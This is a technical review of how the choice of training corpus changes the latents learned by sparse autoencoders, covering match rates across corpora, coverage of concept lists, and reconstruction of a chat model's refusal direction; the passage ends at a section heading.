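In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Seonglae Cho (2025) trained 73 dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. To compare corpora, Cho used TopK dictionaries for layer 8, each with 12,288 latents, of which 16 could fire on any one token. The four corpora were OpenWebText, the Pile, RedPajama (another large open collection for training language models) and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by language models. Cho counted a latent as matched if the highest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any decoder vector in the other dictionary passed a threshold, the same for every comparison.

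| Training corpora | Match rate |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6.2% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11.5% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText twice, with different seeds | 54.9% |
| TinyStories twice, with different seeds | 55.7% |

Cho left out the sixth possible pair, OpenWebText and the Pile, on the grounds that the Pile contains OpenWebText.

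Cho measured seed agreement on both corpora for only one pair, OpenWebText and TinyStories. Seed agreement averages 55.3% across the two, so the corpus effect is 39.8 points and the ratio is 0.28. Two dictionaries trained with different seeds share about 6,800 latents, while two trained on these different corpora share only about 1,900.

The ratios for the other pairs depend on an assumed figure for seed agreement on the Pile and RedPajama. *FaithfulSAE* gives some support for about 55%. It reports seed agreement of 54% on the Pile and 52% on FineWeb for the same layer of GPT-2 small and the same width, although with 48 active latents and a one-to-one rule. With a 55% baseline, the ratio is about 0.1 for TinyStories and RedPajama and about 0.5 for the Pile and RedPajama. Switching between even two broad corpora would then remove almost half of the agreement that remains when only the seed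 changes.

Cho remarks that TinyStories had the lowest match rates even though it is presumably less diverse. The earlier value calculation suggests that the low diversity could be the cause. Children's stories contain hardly any code, citations or web addresses, so an autoencoder trained on them can use all 12,288 latents for distinctions within stories. Many of those distinctions would be too rare in a general corpus to get a latent.

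The corpus may have a larger effect than these figures indicate, because dictionaries that start from the same weights tend to have a higher match rate. Cho trained the Pile and RedPajama dictionaries with only one seed, so that pair probably started from the same weights, and the other pairs may have too. The seed agreement figures compare dictionaries trained with two different seeds, so they don't include this increase.

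Each figure also comes from a single pair of dictionaries, so there is no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs. This matters little for the gap between 15% and 55%, since the four seed agreement figures for this layer and width all lie between 52% and 56%. It matters more for the ranking of the corpora. Cho gives only one rate for each pair, not one from each dictionary.

### Corpus, architecture and sparsity

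Cho also changed one setting at a time while keeping the corpus fixed. JumpReLU, one of the autoencoder types compared, sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

| What differed between the dictionaries | Match rate on OpenWebText | Match rate on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| Seed, with 6,144 latents | 65.9% | 71.4% |
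| Seed, with 3,072 latents | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| TopK and BatchTopK | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| TopK and JumpReLU | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 60.2% | 45.4% |
| 16 and 32 active latents | 55.0% | 49.6% |
| 32 and 64 active latents | 55.5% | 43.0% |
| 16 and 64 active latents | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| Width: latents of 3,072 found in 6,144 | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Width: latents of 3,072 found in 12,288 | 89.2% | 78.2% |
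| Width: latents of 6,144 found in 12,288 | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Width: latents of 6,144 found in 3,072 | 47.2% | 43.5% |
| Width: latents of 12,288 found in 6,144 | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Width: latents of 12,288 found in 3,072 | 25.6% | 22.3% |

Cho concludes that the corpus affects the dictionary more than the seed, the architecture or the sparsity does. Every change of corpus produced a lower match rate than any of those other changes, but sometimes only narrowly. Dictionaries trained on the Pile and RedPajama matched at 29.5%, while quadrupling the number of active latents on TinyStories gave 33.1%. The sizes of these effects depend on how different the two corpora are and how far researchers change the sparsity.

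Width is a partial exception to the ranking. Only 22–26% of the latents in the widest dictionaries had a match in the narrowest, which is lower than the match rate between the Pile and RedPajama dictionaries. But a dictionary of 3,072 latents has little room for the finer distinctions in one of 12,288. In the other direction, 78–89% of the narrow dictionary's latents had a match in the wide one, which is much higher than the match rate between equally wide dictionaries trained on different corpora.

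The effect of architecture is harder to judge. On OpenWebText, dictionaries with different architectures had match rates of 54–60%, about the same as dictionaries trained with different seeds. But if the dictionaries with different architectures shared a seed, the match rate between different seeds is the wrong baseline for them.

Some of the smaller figures may also contain errors. On TinyStories, two different widths have the same seed agreement, 71.37%, and two architecture comparisons have the same match rate, 42.80%. Cho's list of trained dictionaries includes JumpReLU only for TinyStories, but the results include JumpReLU on OpenWebText. None of these figures is used to calculate the ratio of 0.28.

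The two main limitations Cho names are that all the results come from one small model and that the best-match rule may overstate agreement. Encoder vectors also matched less often than decoder vectors, so a rule that required both to match would probably give lower rates. These choices affect both the baseline and the comparisons between corpora, so the ratio between them may change less than the rates.

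### Five mixtures and two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries for two embedding models, Google's Gemini (3,072 dimensions) and NVIDIA's Nemotron (4,096 dimensions). For each model, they used five mixtures of training text. Each dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at once.

The full mixture contains about 90 million embeddings from 13 collections, mostly questions, answers and the passages that support them. To make the other four mixtures, the researchers set aside MIRACL, a multilingual collection, and split the remaining 12 in two ways. One split separates the collections that draw on Wikipedia from those that don't. The other assigns six collections to each side at random.

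The two halves of each split share no collections, but the other pairs overlap. The table below shows how many embeddings each pair shares, based on the collection sizes for Gemini.

| Pair of mixtures | Embeddings in common | Share of the first mixture | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia | None | 0% | 0% |
| Random 1 and random 2 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Non-Wikipedia and random 1 | 6.1 million | 30% | 16% |
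| Wikipedia and random 2 | 10.9 million | 26% | 44% |
| Non-Wikipedia and random 2 | 14.0 million | 70% | 56% |
| Wikipedia and random 1 | 31.3 million | 74% | 84% |
| Full and non-Wikipedia | 20.1 million | 22% | 100% |
| Full and random 2 | 24.9 million | 28% | 100% |
| Full and random 1 | 37.3 million | 42% | 100% |
| Full and Wikipedia | 42.2 million | 47% | 100% |

One-to-one matching at a cosine of 0.7 gave match rates of 26–59% across these ten pairs and both models. Eight of the pairs share some text, so the overlap may partly explain the higher rates. Only the first two pairs in the table use entirely different text.

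The two halves of the random pair have different contents because the researchers assigned whole collections to each half. They are therefore not two samples from one distribution, and the pair is not a true control for the Wikipedia pair. More than half of random 1 comes from PAQ, a set of automatically generated questions and answers about Wikipedia. Random 2 consists mainly of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with web passages. For a true control, the researchers would have had to divide the individual texts at random, so that both halves contained every collection in the same proportions.

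Matching by firing pattern gave similar ranges, 22–49% for Gemini and 29–61% for Nemotron. These ranges cover two results per pair, one on each mixture.

The dictionaries also differ in how often text was repeated in their training. Each trained for the same number of steps, on about 2 billion embeddings drawn repeatedly from its mixture. The non-Wikipedia mixture has fewer distinct texts, so a typical embedding appeared about 102 times in training, compared with about 23 times for the full mixture. Some of the disagreement between the dictionaries could come from this difference in repetition instead of from the subject matter.

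### Principal components and random seeds as baselines

Peng and colleagues compared their match rates with those from principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They used all 3,072 or 4,096 components for each mixture and also counted components pointing in opposite directions as matches. At most 15% of the components matched between mixtures, and the median was 1%.

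PCA has no random seed, so repeating it on the same data gives the same directions. The fall in its match rate from 100% to 15% or less is therefore due entirely to the change of data. This shows that the mixtures are not so similar that any method would find the same directions in both.

PCA is a weak baseline because when several components have almost the same variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them into entirely different directions. Sparse dictionaries could therefore depend much less on the corpus than PCA does and still depend on it heavily.

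Comparing these match rates with those between dictionaries that differ only in seed would show how much of the mismatch comes from the corpus. Peng and colleagues measured seed agreement only for Gemini on the full mixture, and not at 16,384 latents, the width used in the corpus comparison. When they changed the seed, 91.8% of directions still matched with 512 latents, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. Seed agreement at 16,384 latents is probably between 54.5% and 87.0%.

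| Assumed seed agreement at 16,384 latents | Ratio for the lowest match rate (26%) | Ratio for the highest match rate (59%) |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 65% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 54.5% | 0.48 | 1.08 |

The middle row is calculated as if agreement falls by the same number of points each time the width doubles. The corpus effect would then be about 39 points for the least similar pair and 6 for the most similar. These figures are rough, partly because the lowest and highest rates may come from Nemotron, for which there is no seed agreement figure.

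### Latents that are prevalent in both corpora

The recovery theorem predicts that two dictionaries will share the atoms that are prevalent in both corpora. Peng and colleagues tested this on the two pairs of mixtures with no text in common. They measured a latent's prevalence as the share of texts on which its activation exceeded the median positive activation in its dictionary. They calculated each latent's share in both corpora and kept the smaller value, so a latent that fires on 2% of the texts in one corpus and 0.01% in the other scores 0.01%.

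They then measured how well this score separates latents with a match in the other dictionary from those without one. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen matched latent has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmatched one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the score does no better than chance. Across eight comparisons, four for each model, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93. It stayed between 0.83 and 0.92 when they left out latents with a score of zero, so the result doesn't depend on latents that are inactive in one of the corpora.

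This is good evidence that common latents have matches across corpora more often than rare ones. It is weaker evidence that prevalence in the second corpus specifically matters, because common latents are more reproducible in general. Peng and colleagues found that, within a single corpus, prevalence also predicts which latents have a counterpart in every wider dictionary, with an AUC of 0.80–0.92 for dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more. This fits the earlier finding that unstable latents in GPT-2 fire less often than stable ones. A latent with a high score in both corpora is common in the corpus its dictionary was trained on, so it would have a better chance of a match even if the second dictionary were trained on the same text.

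A stricter test would compare latents that are equally prevalent in their own training corpus. Suppose one group of latents from a Wikipedia dictionary fires on 1% of Wikipedia texts and 1% of other texts, while another group fires on 1% of Wikipedia texts and 0.01% of other texts. If the corpus determines which latents appear, the first group should match much more often in a dictionary trained on the other texts, but the two groups should match about equally often in a second Wikipedia dictionary. The difference between those two results would isolate the effect of the second corpus.

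### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Cho's match rate of 29.5% between the Pile and RedPajama lies within the range of 26–59% that Peng and colleagues found. Whether this rate looks low or high depends on the comparison. It is well below the agreement of about 55% after a change of seed, but well above the median of 1% for PCA after a change of corpus.

The lower rates in Cho's experiments are probably due largely to the choice of text. The three lowest rates all involve TinyStories, an extreme case because it consists of children's stories. The mixtures that Peng and colleagues used consist largely of factual questions and passages, and most pairs of mixtures have some of these in common. Nobody has measured the effect of replacing those mixtures with text as different as children's stories.

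The type of activation may matter too. GPT-2 produces a vector for every token, so its dictionaries need latents for features such as word fragments, punctuation and indentation, which can differ greatly between corpora. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, meant to capture what the text is about. Two collections of factual questions could therefore produce similar latents even if their wording and layout differ. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study trained both kinds of dictionary on the same pair of corpora.

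Cho found a lower match rate than Peng and colleagues, although two differences in method should have raised it. Cho used a best-match rule, while Peng and colleagues required one-to-one matches. Cho also probably used the same starting weights for different corpora, while Peng and colleagues set the seed separately for each run. The number of active latents might instead explain the lower rate, since Cho allowed 16 at once and Peng and colleagues allowed 64, but Cho's own comparisons show no simple relationship between sparsity and agreement.

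### Other dictionaries from different corpora

Several other projects trained dictionaries that could be matched across corpora but did not report a match rate. *FaithfulSAE* comes closest to reporting one. For five language models, it describes dictionaries trained on the Pile, on FineWeb and on text generated by the model itself, all with the same two seeds. However, it matches only dictionaries trained on the same corpus, and compares corpora by reconstruction.

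Seed agreement varied in their results. For Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% on the model's own text but only 13% on FLAN, a collection of instructions and responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 9–11% on all three corpora, so even if every latent changed, the match rate could fall by only about 10 points.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* compares dictionaries trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2. It shows the encoder and decoder cosine similarities of matched latents in a scatter plot but gives no overall match rate. The training recipes also differed, so a match rate would not have isolated the effect of the medical text. An earlier student project, *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, set out to compare two datasets from the same distribution. This would have been a useful control, but the project gives no separate result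 for it.

### Good reconstruction without shared latents

Reconstruction is easier to compare than individual latents, and some researchers use it as a substitute. Cho later tested how well GPT-2 dictionaries trained on each corpus reconstruct activations from the others, using 10,000 sequences per corpus. Dictionaries trained on TinyStories did poorly on other text. Those trained on web text did fairly well on one another's corpora, explaining most of the variation. Cho did not match latents directly, but took this as a sign that the composition of the learned latents stays consistent across corpora.

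Two dictionaries can reconstruct each other's data well without sharing many directions, as the PCA baseline shows. A complete set of principal components can reconstruct any activation vector perfectly, so two such sets from different mixtures would reconstruct each other's data without error. Yet Peng and colleagues found that at most 15% of the sets' directions match. Reconstruction tests only whether a dictionary's directions can be combined to give the right vector, and many different sets of directions can do that.

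Reconstruction is harder for a sparse dictionary, because it can use only a few directions at a time. Good reconstruction on a new corpus is therefore some evidence that the dictionary has useful directions for that text. But sparse dictionaries can reconstruct similarly well while sharing few latents, as happened when Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training text.

Tests that use single latents can also miss the difference. Ghosh and colleagues measured how accurately the best single latent in each dictionary detected a given concept. Accuracy was broadly similar for dictionaries trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, and sometimes higher with 5 million. Yet the encoder and decoder runs both matched a latent for medical terms, especially about cancer, with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. The pair's average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

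When explained variance is close to 1, large relative increases in error also look small. If a dictionary explains 99% of the variance on its own corpus and 97% on another, the unexplained part has tripled. Cho's results followed this pattern, with squared error and damage to GPT-2's predictions two to three times higher on other web corpora than on the training corpus.

A few directions can also dominate the score. GPT-2 has massive activations, so a dictionary for its middle layer could explain nearly all the variation while missing most of what the model represents. Cho normalised the activations for TopK dictionaries, which should reduce this problem, but rare concepts would still barely affect the score.

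*FaithfulSAE* reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries trained on FineWeb had slightly higher seed agreement than those trained on the model's own text (9.4% and 9.1%). But across the test corpora, the FineWeb dictionaries' reconstructions damaged the model's predictions considerably more. The best corpus for reproducible latents may therefore differ from the best corpus for reconstruction that carries over to other text.

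## Whether a dictionary covers a fixed list of concepts

Two dictionaries could share few latents and still both contain every concept a particular user wants to find. Coverage measures this by comparing each dictionary with a human-written list of concepts, such as countries or chemical elements. Changing the training corpus can change a dictionary's coverage, but the best evidence for this comes from studies of a single concept, a chat model's refusal of harmful requests.

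### Measuring coverage

A concept, as *Position* (2025) defines it, is a qualitative characteristic that an input either has or lacks. A latent with a threshold on its activation also gives a yes-or-no answer for every input, so researchers can score it as a detector of the concept. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the list of concepts before training any dictionary, so that nobody can pick concepts because one dictionary happens to have good latents for them.
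2. Collect text with and without each concept, label it, and divide it into a selection half and a test half.
3. Run the language model on all of this text and record the activations of every latent in each dictionary.
4. For each concept, find the latent and threshold that best separate the labelled examples in the selection half.
5. Score the same latent, with the same threshold, on the test half.
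6. Count the concepts whose test score is above a cut-off chosen in advance.

The usual score is F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of texts with the concept on which the latent fires, *FP* the number of texts without the concept on which it fires, and *FN* the number of texts with the concept that it misses. If a latent fires on 80 out of 100 texts about chemistry and on 20 other texts, its F1 is 0.8. For a list of concepts *G* and a cut-off *c*,

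$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of concepts in } G \text{ with test F1 above } c}{\text{number of concepts in } G}$$

An earlier definition averages the F1 scores instead. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, applied it to small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games, whose positions a computer can label exactly. One of their chess lists has 768 concepts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

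Two dictionaries with the same average score can cover very different shares of the list. A dictionary that scores 0.55 on every concept has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. With a cut-off of 0.6, the first dictionary covers none of the concepts and the second covers half.

### Prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues followed nearly the same steps with three sets of labelled examples, which together contain 834 concepts.

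| Set | Labelled examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters and 216 two-letter beginnings |
| Cities | 69,182 cities | 6 continents and 87 countries |
| Species | 382,781 names for 123,495 species | 499 biological groups, from 4 kingdoms down to 43 genera |

The labels come from spelling and public databases, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of the latents. Each concept has at least 100 examples. The researchers split the examples into a selection half and a test half, dividing words evenly within each two-letter prefix and cities evenly within each country. For each concept, they tried every latent active in the selection half, with every positive activation value as a threshold. They counted a concept as recovered if the chosen latent had an F1 above 0.6 in the test half.

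They ran this test on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, all trained on the full mixture of text. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths for every level of all three hierarchies. The corpus never changed, so this result is only about width. The same test would work on their dictionaries trained with and without Wikipedia, since species names and small cities may be much more common in one corpus than in the other.

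The labelled text also affects whether a dictionary appears to cover a concept. Peng and colleagues put each city name in a question, such as "what continent is [city] in", because none of their dictionaries reliably detected the continent without the question.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latents that best detected this on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about short passages. At one layer, these latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, though other latents in the dictionary did well on those three sets. Labelled text that resembles one of two training corpora could therefore favour the dictionary trained on that corpus.

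### Equal coverage with few shared latents

Coverage and the match rate can lead to very different conclusions about the same two dictionaries. In an invented example, dictionaries A and B each have 1,000 latents, and the list has 50 concepts. Each dictionary covers 40 of the concepts, with a different latent for each, so both have 80% coverage. They both cover 35 of the same concepts. The table shows the result of matching their latents one-to-one with a cosine threshold of 0.7.

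| Latents in dictionary A | Number | Matched in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept that both cover, with similar directions | 25 | 25 |
| Detect a concept that both cover, with different directions | 10 | 0 |
| Detect a concept that only A covers | 5 | 0 |
| Detect nothing on the list | 960 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The match rate is only 20%. Most of the mismatch comes from latents that are unrelated to the list, but ten pairs detect the same concept and still fail to match. One of these pairs might detect legal citations, with A's latent pointing along the citation direction and B's along that direction plus 1.2 times a perpendicular direction for court names. Their cosine similarity would be 0.64, just below the threshold. If the labelled texts are whole passages, and those with citations also name courts, both latents could detect the citations almost perfectly.

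Coverage can also fall while the match rate stays high. If the other 960 latents all matched but B had no latent for any concept on the list, the match rate would be 96% while coverage fell from 80% to zero. An auditor interested in those 50 concepts would learn almost nothing from the match rate.

Dictionaries that cover the same number of concepts can cover different ones. A and B each cover five that the other lacks. Researchers should report the result for each concept as well as the total, and repeat the test with several seeds per corpus to separate the effect of the corpus from chance.

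### Controls for a coverage test

If two dictionaries differ in how well they cover a concept, the difference may only reflect how often the concept appears in their training corpora. Researchers can check this by counting each concept in both corpora. If a dictionary trained on legal text covers legal concepts better, they can compare its coverage of those concepts with the other dictionary's coverage of concepts that appear just as often in that dictionary's corpus. If coverage is equal, frequency is enough to explain the difference. If a gap remains, something else may matter, such as which concepts appear together.

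Searching thousands of latents also creates a risk of lucky matches. Suppose that only 3 of 1,000 texts in the selection half contain a concept, and that each of 32,768 latents fires on 3 texts at random. Any one latent has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of firing on at least two of the three texts that contain the concept, which would give it an F1 of at least 0.67, but there is a 45% chance that at least one latent will do so. If the test half has the same numbers, the selected latent again has only a 1 in 56,000 chance of reaching that F1. The selection and test texts must therefore be separate.

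A separate test half doesn't protect against an easy target. If a fraction *p* of the test texts contain the concept, a latent that fires on every text has an F1 of

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This exceeds 0.6 whenever *p* is above 43%, so a cut-off of 0.6 means little for very common concepts. The same formula applies when a narrow latent stands in for a broad one. A perfect latent for Australian cities would pass as a latent for Oceania if more than 43% of the Oceanian cities in the test were Australian. Peng and colleagues require two different latents when they count how often a dictionary recovers both a broad category and a narrower one within it.

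Random directions give another baseline. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored how well individual directions in an image model captured broad categories. Of 491,520 latents, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. A study of language models could make the same comparison by putting random directions through its full selection and test procedure.

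Finally, researchers need to know whether the model represents the concept. They can test this by training a linear probe on the selection half. The probe is a classifier that uses all the coordinates of the raw activation vector. If the probe detects a concept and no latent does, the dictionary has failed to isolate information that was available. If the probe fails too, the missing latent is weak evidence that the dictionary has a gap. Both dictionaries describe the same activation site, so one probe per concept is enough.

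Probes often do better than latents. On SQuAD, Heindrich and colleagues' probe had an accuracy of about 0.9, against 0.8 for the best latent. On Imagenette, a collection of photographs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation. The best combinations of latents scored 0.897 with a TopK dictionary and 0.752 with a ReLU one. The comparison is uneven because labels are used to train the classifier but not the dictionary.

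Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that latents sometimes beat other classifier inputs on individual datasets, but adding latents to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. A probe is therefore a demanding benchmark for a single latent, but it is limited as a control because it can find information that the model never uses.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

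In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early study of coverage in a large commercial model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the concept, or part of it, was the most important part of the explanation. A latent explained as responding to mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just qualify, but one whose explanation only gave Feynman as an example of such physicists would not.

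Unlike the F1 test, this method checks only whether a suitable latent exists, not how often that latent misses the concept. It still revealed large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, which showed, as a probe would, that the model had the knowledge. Yet in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

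Templeton and colleagues then studied four groups of concepts: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each group had 100–200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training corpus. This overcounted a few concepts, such as the element lead, whose name has other meanings.

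Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rare ones didn't. Wider dictionaries included rarer concepts, and the frequency needed was similar in all four groups. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting a latent was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so this frequency is a little below 83 mentions per billion tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell roughly on one S-shaped curve.

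If the rule also holds when the corpus changes, making a concept ten times as common would let a dictionary with a tenth as many live latents include it. But Templeton and colleagues couldn't establish that the dictionary's corpus was the reason some concepts were missing. That corpus closely resembled the model's pretraining text, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The dictionary may have lacked a latent because its corpus seldom contained the concept, or because the model had learned a weaker representation of it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the corpus.

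### The refusal direction on web text and chat text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, did this for one concept. They trained two ReLU dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the residual stream about halfway through Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One dictionary used the Pile as its training corpus, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various language models. Each trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers put both corpora into the model's chat format, presenting each Pile document as a user message.

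Each dictionary reconstructed its own kind of text better, and with fewer active latents.

| Training corpus | Evaluation text | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | LmSys | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| LmSys | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

These differences are moderate, and each figure comes from only 20 passages. The gap was much larger on the concept the researchers cared about, the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had earlier linked this direction to whether a chat model refuses a request. To compute it, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation vector for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones:

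$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The test uses the activation at the last token before the model's reply. Since *r* comes from the raw activations, the model must contain the information. This is a coverage test with a list of one concept, but it measures how well latents reconstruct a direction rather than their F1.

Putting the same activations through a dictionary gives a reconstructed refusal direction. The decoder's constant term cancels, which leaves

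$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\bar{z}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

Each latent's contribution is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of instruction. The LmSys dictionary's reconstruction had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction and a lower squared error than the Pile dictionary's. The LmSys dictionary also had a single latent much closer to the true direction than any Pile latent.

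The researchers then tested how many latents each dictionary needs to approximate *r*. They ranked the latents by the size of their contributions, kept the top *k*, and fitted new weights to bring the sum as close as possible to *r*. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to get closer to *r* than one latent from the LmSys dictionary. Choosing the latents differently might reduce that number, because the largest contributions don't always make the best combination.

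The three largest contributions show how differently the dictionaries divide the concept. A positive difference means the latent is more active on harmful instructions. Control tokens are markers that separate turns in the chat format.

| Training corpus | Difference in average activation | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys | 1.55 | Control tokens after a harmful request, before a refusal |
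| LmSys | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| LmSys | −0.79 | Control tokens after a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | Control tokens, often after the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks and some control tokens, often in chemistry text |
| Pile | −0.84 | Control tokens after a harmless instruction |

Kissane and colleagues labelled both sets of latents using the same 4 million tokens of LmSys text, so the contrast doesn't come from the text used for labelling. They describe their labelling as shallow. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The Pile dictionary therefore had a latent for a related but broader concept.

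Kissane and colleagues' explanation is that text about harmful things is common in the Pile, while harmful *instructions* are rare. Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept would need to appear roughly 12,000 times in 400 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with 32,768 live latents. But that rule is based on word counts and a different model, and the paper doesn't report how often harmful instructions appear in either corpus. The frequency explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

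The amount of text doesn't explain the result. A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions in LmSys also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did, even though it was trained on a quarter as much text (about 100 million tokens).

### Corpus and checkpoint

Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat is a fine-tuned version of a base model, which has had pretraining but no chat training. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a dictionary for a chat behaviour should come from the chat model itself, whatever the corpus. They trained two more dictionaries on activations from the base model, one with each corpus, and kept the training tokens, settings and chat format the same. The target was always the chat model's refusal direction.

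The dictionary from the base model and LmSys text reconstructed this direction better than the dictionary from the chat model and Pile text. It also had a single latent closer to the direction. If *s* is the reconstruction score, the difference between these two dictionaries is

$$s_{\text{base, LmSys}} - s_{\text{chat, Pile}} = \left(s_{\text{chat, LmSys}} - s_{\text{chat, Pile}}\right) - \left(s_{\text{chat, LmSys}} - s_{\text{base, LmSys}}\right)$$

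The first bracket is the gain from using chat text when the model is fixed as the chat model, and the second is the gain from using the chat model when the text is fixed as chat text. The left-hand side is positive, so the corpus mattered more than the checkpoint on this task.

The main weakness is that the researchers trained only one dictionary per condition. Three dictionaries trained on LmSys text outperformed the one trained on the chat model with Pile text, so luck with the LmSys runs is an unlikely explanation. But all three comparisons use the same Pile dictionary. If its random seed gave it unusually poor latents for refusal, every comparison would exaggerate the effect of the corpus. The researchers recommend varying the seed and the sparsity penalty, and caution that the results may not extend to larger models or other types of autoencoder.

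The choice of target also favours LmSys. Refusal is a chat concept, and the study does not test a concept that is common in web text but rare in chat. The study therefore shows that a chat corpus can reveal something that a web corpus obscures, but not that chat text gives better coverage overall.

### Later tests on other models

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated part of the comparison on Gemma 2 9B IT, a much larger chat model. The model's existing Gemma Scope dictionaries had been trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, much like Kissane and colleagues' Pile dictionary. The team trained new dictionaries entirely on chat data and also continued training the old ones on it. Both methods made the best single latent better at detecting harmful requests, in agreement with the earlier study, and the two methods gave similar results.

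The probe on raw activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets and with new attempts to disguise the request. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the best latent and the probe. The original corpus was therefore partly responsible for the gap, but changing it didn't produce a clean latent for harmful intent.

Adding the probe's own training prompts to the chat data made no clear difference, even when the researchers repeated them. This fits poorly with a simple frequency explanation, which predicts that more examples of a concept would improve its latent. But the effect might have been too small to detect given the variation between training runs. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of several concepts, in which case no single latent would represent it well, however often it appeared.

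The reconstructions kept most of the information the probes needed. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the raw ones, its performance on the new datasets fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and by 0.039 with the dictionary trained further on chat data. The chat data may therefore have helped mainly by gathering that information into fewer latents.

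Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) further test the web-text half of the result in *Feature Drift*. They trained a TopK dictionary of 65,536 latents on activations from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using 2 billion tokens of general pretraining text. They then tried to rebuild the chat version's refusal direction from the dictionary's latents. The cosine similarity with the true direction was 0.10 with one latent and 0.51 with 64. The dictionary was twice as wide as those for Qwen and was trained on five times as much text, but neither the extra width nor the extra text was enough to give a compact representation of refusal. The researchers didn't run the same test on a dictionary trained on chat text, so the result can't show how much the corpus contributed.

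They also measured how much reconstruction worsens when a dictionary trained on a base model is applied to chat data. Switching from pretraining text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added 2–3%. This fits the finding that text matters more than the checkpoint. However, neither switch made much difference in their Qwen2.5 models, which they attribute to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining text. If the same is true of Qwen1.5, its base and chat versions may be unusually similar, and the checkpoint could matter more in other model families.

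### What a list leaves out

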